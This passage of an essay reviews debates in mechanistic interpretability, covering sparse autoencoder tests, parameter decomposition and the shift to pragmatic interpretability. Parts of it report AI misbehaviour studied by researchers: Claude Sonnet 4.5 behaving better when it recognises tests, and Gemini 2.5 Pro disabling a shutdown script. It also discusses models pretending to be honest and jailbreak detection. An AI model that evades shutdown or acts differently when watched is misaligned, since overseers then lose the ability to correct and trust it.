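Later research supports Tan's doubts about treating interpretable features as evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar to those of autoencoders trained on the activations of trained transformers.

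*SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) made the same comparison with the language model Pythia-1B, using a wider range of tests, and found differences between the trained and random models. The autoencoder for the trained model had only slightly better interpretability scores, but it did much better on most tests with labelled data, such as whether a few of its entries can identify a known concept. One test favoured the random model, though its low starting accuracy makes that result hard to interpret.

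In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover features that are already known. They built artificial activations that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time, and set four types of autoencoder to the correct numbers of total and active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The features they recovered were mostly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the true features, even where superposition holds, so good reconstruction is weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

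They also compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because one of the strongest of these versions lets each learned direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so turning one by 37 degrees towards a true feature can raise its cosine similarity with that feature from about 0 to 0.6. The direction is then no longer random in any useful sense. Korznikov and colleagues show that the standard tests are too lenient,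 but not that autoencoders learn nothing.

Autoencoders probably do not learn a set of basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned, many of which split into simpler parts. A direction for Einstein, for example, split into ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. This resembles the giraffe direction in Mendel's example. They also found that small autoencoders miss information that larger ones capture, so no single size gives a complete list.

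*SplInterp* compares an autoencoder with k-means, the kind of comparison Tan proposed, but on only 100 points in two dimensions. The autoencoder was more accurate than k-means but less accurate than a version of k-means that also fits a line through each cluster. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) develops a similar idea for language models, dividing activation space into regions and fitting a few directions within each.

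Clusters can also be parts of a real structure in the model. Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of the sparse autoencoder and found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Each feature looks like a cluster on its own, but together they closely reproduce the curve. Bhalla and colleagues find that autoencoders often divide a curve less neatly, into a redundant mixture of narrow and broad features. They think this explains several earlier disappointments, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can divide a curve differently, and pushing the activations along one feature's direction moves them off the curve. This partly answers Tan's question. Sparse autoencoders do find structure, but they often break it up in ways that have more to do with the method than with the model.

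### Are there "killer applications"?

Tan ranked practical uses very highly, but sparse autoencoders did badly in the best-known test of their practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to detect users with harmful intentions from the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to generalize better to the new prompts.

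An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder loses some of the relevant information.

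This result comes from one task, and Smith and colleagues say that it would not have changed their minds by itself. They gave more weight to the number of similar failures elsewhere and to how rarely autoencoders had beaten simple methods. Autoencoders helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could find such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they compared them with a strong enough alternative.

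The best case for autoencoders is that these tests measure the wrong ability. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are good at discovering unknown ones. Researchers can train a probe for harmful intent by labelling examples of it, but they can't do this for a problem they haven't identified. Smith and colleagues also remain hopeful about using autoencoders to investigate unexplained failures, and mention auditing models as a possible use. Bhalla and colleagues cite two uses of this sort, debugging models that companies have deployed and finding candidate biological markers in a model trained on epigenetic data. The argument is plausible, but discovery is harder to score than detection, and Kantamneni's results are a reason to compare every such success with a simpler method.

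But Tan asked about all the candidate paradigms, and linear probes, which did best in DeepMind's test, apply the idea that models represent things linearly. Smith and colleagues expect such probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models with little compute. It is less clear how much the theory contributed to this result, because researchers were training linear probes years before *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised the hypothesis in 2022.

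### Do singular learning theory and computational mechanics make successful predictions?

Research on singular learning theory has moved beyond the two-layer models that Tan knew of. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the theory to measure susceptibilities in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. Susceptibilities are roughly how strongly the parts of a model respond to a small change in the data. The researchers group tokens that produce similar responses and look for sparse autoencoder features that match the groups. One matching feature was active in 93.3% of the contexts in its group but only 4.3% of the contexts in other groups.

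The low second number is more informative, since the researchers accepted a match only if the feature was active in at least 80% of its group. Agreement between two very different methods suggests that both detect something real in the model. It also helps with another of Tan's doubts, about how singular learning theory connects with the rest of interpretability. But the researchers matched their groups to features that another method had already found, so this isn't the advance prediction Tan asked for.

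The weekday experiments bear indirectly on computational mechanics. In the small transformers that Tan cites, a state of uncertainty lies between the corners that stand for certainty. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a large model similarly places "Monday or Tuesday" between Monday and Tuesday. They used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. The activations varied mainly in how far they extended along a single day's direction, rather than in their position between the two days. This doesn't refute computational mechanics, because the theory concerns the hidden states that help to predict the next token, and the model may keep those probabilities elsewhere in its activations. But researchers can't assume that the shapes they find in small transformers will reappear wherever a large model is uncertain.

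## Does the field have a paradigm, and does it need one?

In June 2025, Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability has never been pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of the mind through networks of simple units. Sharkey uses "paradigm" to mean a set of concepts, theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, which is close to Kuhn's broadest sense.

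Interpretability has clearly inherited much from connectionism and neuroscience. Connectionists already thought that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that excite a neuron most, as Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959, and switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists disable brain tissue by cooling or burning it. The method behind sparse autoencoders goes back to vision research in the 1990s. The two fields also have similar standards for what counts as a discovery, such as a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston in neuroscience and an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump in interpretability.

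A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that these parallels prove much. Many of the ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate, and researchers in almost every science switch things off to see what happens. Even if Sharkey is right about where the ideas came from, the field may still lack a good paradigm. Sharkey calls the inheritance unfortunate, because computational neuroscience has made little progress in explaining brains. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment shows how neuroscience's methods can mislead even when researchers can measure everything.

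### Two waves and a crisis

Within this paradigm Sharkey identifies smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers had to convince sceptics that neural networks contain any interpretable structure, so finding some was a contribution in itself. Polysemantic neurons ended that wave, because researchers had hoped to explain networks one neuron at a time. Neuroscientists had known of such neurons for years as "mixed selectivity" neurons. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers turned from neurons to directions, which they soon tried to find with sparse autoencoders.

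Sharkey thinks this wave is now in crisis, and lists anomalies that it can't explain. Tan had already raised several of them, such as the lack of a definition of a feature and the shapes that features form. Others concern sparse autoencoders. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. Researchers also have no agreed account of what it means for one representation to span several layers or attention heads. Sharkey sees Google DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders as the final trigger for the crisis.

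The list is good evidence that the second wave has problems. Sharkey's evidence for a crisis in Kuhn's sense is weaker, because it is mostly an impression that researchers have become more willing to question basic assumptions. Sharkey also grants that some researchers don't feel this discontent and are still making progress with second-wave methods.

### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's tentative way out is to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. Parameter decomposition writes all the weights, θ, as a sum of components:

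θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The components should be faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (as few as possible are needed for any one input) and simple (each contains as little machinery as possible). For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the model's response to a prompt about chess. Sharkey calls such components mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

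In theory, this would resolve several of the anomalies. A mechanism can span many attention heads, so representations spread across many of them need no special treatment. The components must also add up to the original weights, so none can be missing, and there is a limit to how finely researchers can split them.

Adam Shai, whose work on computational mechanics Tan had cited, objected that the same case could be made for decomposing activations. Shai rewrote part of Sharkey's argument as a pitch for a supposedly new paradigm called "Activation Decomposition" and asked why decomposing parameters was so fundamentally different. Sharkey replied that the post had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a third wave. Researchers had designed parameter decomposition to fix the second wave's anomalies, so it was bound to resemble the second wave. But Sharkey expected it to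 clear up some of the confusion about words like "feature" and "circuit".

Sharkey's team has since applied the idea to a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Given activations x, piece c adds u_c(v_c · x) to the output. It reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c, so it adds nothing when x is perpendicular to v_c. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.

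A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. The method then shrinks the pieces and checks that the model's output stays the same. A piece with a score of 1 must stay unchanged, but a piece with a score of 0 can be multiplied by anything between 0 and 1. The simpler test of removing all the unnecessary pieces at once is too lenient, because if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, although removing either alone would. The output should therefore stay the same under every permitted combination of multipliers. There are too many combinations to try, so Bushnaq and colleagues use some random ones and some that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

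The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 mattered at any one token. Many were easy to interpret, and in the attention layers they typically spanned several heads, as Sharkey had hoped. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they learned to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

But the pieces do not yet faithfully describe the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with a score above zero, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output also changed drastically when the optimiser had 160 steps instead of 20 to look for a damaging combination. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps. In some decompositions, a few pieces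 also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, the problem that ended the first wave.

An outside test on larger models had worse results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix from each of three models into pieces. They showed a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

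| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what part of a network does to its input. Cao and colleagues' own method learns a sparse set of activation features and uses the same set to determine which pieces of the weights are active. Their comparison has a common weakness, since they built one of the methods being compared. Bushnaq and colleagues also designed their method to decompose a whole model at once. Still, its chance-level score on two of the three models suggests that the method doesn't yet scale.

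These results support Shai. The best method overall uses activations to find the pieces. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder, which most researchers regard as a way to decompose activations, can be treated as a special case of parameter decomposition. They left out the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Sharkey's claim that no mechanism can be missing depends on that requirement.

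### How much of the dispute is about words?

Sharkey conceded that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic depends on which field it is counted as part of. As part of machine learning, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", since researchers have had to fight for its recognition there and to establish agreed facts, concepts and practices. Shai suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often just mean that it currently has no good paradigm, and asked whether the distinction should change what anyone does. Sharkey thought it probably shouldn't.

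Tan and Sharkey therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find the field's current ideas unsatisfactory, for many of the same reasons. Tan denies that the field has a *good* paradigm, while Sharkey says it has a paradigm and would like a better one.

The commenter TsviBT asked Sharkey what people should say instead of "pre-paradigmatic" when they mean that a field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Tan suggested "mech interp lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted a single word, because a word marks such fields as a category with common features and implications for how to do research in them. Tan agreed that words can help people coordinate, but couldn't see what idea his phrase failed to express. The exchange ended with the possibilities that good paradigms for the area could exist, that we probably want them, and that their absence should shape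 current work.

Those additions are not verbal. "Pre-paradigmatic" suggests that a paradigm is on its way, whereas a field could lack good paradigms forever.

The field's name causes similar trouble. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strictest, a mechanistic explanation must make a claim about causes. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to one community of researchers, or to interpretability research as a whole. Someone who means the community will find more shared methods and assumptions than someone who means all of interpretability. One of Sharkey's commenters complained that his history leaves out most research on explainable AI, where people had long discussed many of the same problems.

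### Tan's move to prosaic interpretability

Tan argued in July 2024 that researchers need paradigms, but by December had decided to work without one. Tan wanted to know a powerful model's goals and beliefs, but the circuits researchers had found explained much simpler things. Researchers also disagreed about what features are and how to extract them, and Tan didn't expect this to change soon. Meanwhile, companies were building models into larger systems with tools and other software, which researchers would miss if they studied only a single transformer.

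Tan called the alternative "prosaic interpretability". It starts from experiments and builds rough ideas about how models think, without relying much on any existing theory of neural networks. Tan's main examples came from Owain Evans. His group found, for instance, that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, which they called the reversal curse. Tan compared this work to inoculation, which people practised long before they had a germ theory of disease.

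The obvious objection is Tan's own argument from July that data mislead researchers who have no paradigm. Tan comes closest to answering it with a rule to adopt any idea that predicts well and drop any that doesn't. This rule helps, but the early electricians Kuhn describes had no shared paradigm and could still predict the effects they favoured.

A commenter named Rudolf objected that the papers Tan praised mostly find regularities in how a model's outputs depend on its inputs and training data, rather than studying its internals. Rudolf suggested names such as "model psychology" for this work. Tan conceded that "model internals" was a misnomer and that the real goal was understanding what a model does rather than how its parts represent things. But Tan wanted to keep the word "interpretability", partly because the aims were similar and partly because researchers already used it for building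 simple models that predict a complicated model's behaviour.

By the definition of mechanistic interpretability used here, Tan had left the field rather than found a new way to do it. Behavioural and mechanistic work can still help each other. For example, behavioural work found the reversal curse, and another commenter argued that what researchers know about how networks recall facts mostly explains it.

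Tan agreed with a third commenter that the main disagreement is about how soon powerful AI will arrive. A slow search for a deep theory may be the best approach if powerful AI is decades away, but the theory may come too late if it is only a few years away. Some people expected better AI to speed up the search enough to make up for the shorter time, but Tan was not convinced.

### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

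A year later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, took a similar step. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Tan welcomed the post and said it made the case in much more detail than Tan had.

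Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector worked better than sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind concludes from this that partial understanding can be enough.

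Partial understanding also leaves it uncertain whether the steering vector revealed the misbehaviour or caused it, since the vector might itself have contained something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but doubts that it happened here. Tan's own experiments had shown that steering vectors can pick up unintended things, and a better theory of what they contain would make this possibility easier to rule out.

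In other cases the team didn't need to examine a model's internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied.

Richard Ngo, one of the researchers Tan had quoted in July, objected that people who choose research for its expected impact rarely make the most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Rohin Shah, whom Tan had also quoted, replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure in advance that they will. Ngo agreed that such methods might work, but thought that relying on them meant "getting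 lucky" in a way that relying on principled understanding would not.

The Google DeepMind team accepts part of Ngo's objection. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they want some researchers to do it. They think researchers now do too much of it because they enjoy it, and advise checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable. That deadline could end valuable slow work like Darwin's, but it could also end work on many ideas that are wrong.

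David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues from the history of glass. The glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made spectacles, which were useful, and Galileo later ground Murano glass into telescope lenses to look at the sky, which had no practical purpose. After a reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, Bau added that Copernicus's theory had shaped what Galileo was looking for. The corrected story supports Tan's original position better than it supports curiosity alone, because Galileo had a theory he could use to interpret the moons of Jupiter.

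The strongest defence of the old goal of full understanding is Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that full understanding would make it much easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, for instance that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Gao also argues that future AI will probably differ from today's, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

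Gao also argues that researchers can measure the progress of ambitious research. They can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanations predict, and see how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the stronger ones. Gao's main example of progress is a way to train models so that their circuits are simple. The circuit that Tan called the most interesting yet found has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the new models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the method creates models that are easier to interpret instead of explaining existing ones.

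One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. The commenter also saw no reason to call Gao's goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for answers that are just more reliable than those of other methods. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that it is worth attempting because success would be very valuable.

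Later replies focus on how to measure success. *balancing rigor and utility* supports the pragmatic turn but warns, as Google DeepMind had, that the more researchers optimise for a stand-in task, the less it tells them about the real goal. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and argues that understanding will lose out, because interpretability methods require more resources and must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. Google DeepMind would answer that a task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a goal deliberately hidden in a model. But the Gemini case illustrates the critic's fear, since the team stopped once the simple method worked and learned nothing about the model's internals.

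Sharkey's definition of a paradigm includes standards for what counts as a contribution, and researchers plainly disagree on these standards. Gao would count a small circuit that completely explains one behaviour as a success, but Google DeepMind would first ask what someone could do with it. This disagreement is better evidence than Tan's scores that the field lacks a shared paradigm.

### A general theory from outside the field?

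Researchers elsewhere are still pursuing the general theory that Tan began with. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that parts of one already exist and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". The theory would start from how training works and predict overall quantities, such as how a network's performance changes with its size, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule.

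One of their best examples concerns the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. The best rate normally changes as networks get wider, so finding it for a large model takes a lot of compute. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that theorists still can't predict other important numbers from first principles, including the exponents in the laws that relate performance to size. They also admit that a theory of large language models will take a long time.

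They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Theorists could work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, including the assumption that features are directions, and might finally define "feature". Interpretability researchers would in turn give theorists findings to explain. They have already done this by finding that language models represent the months in a circle, which Karkada and colleagues later derived from word statistics. One member of that group also worked on the learning mechanics paper.

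If the comparison is right, even a complete learning mechanics would not be the paradigm Tan wanted. Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Tan makes the same complaint about the mathematical framework for transformers.
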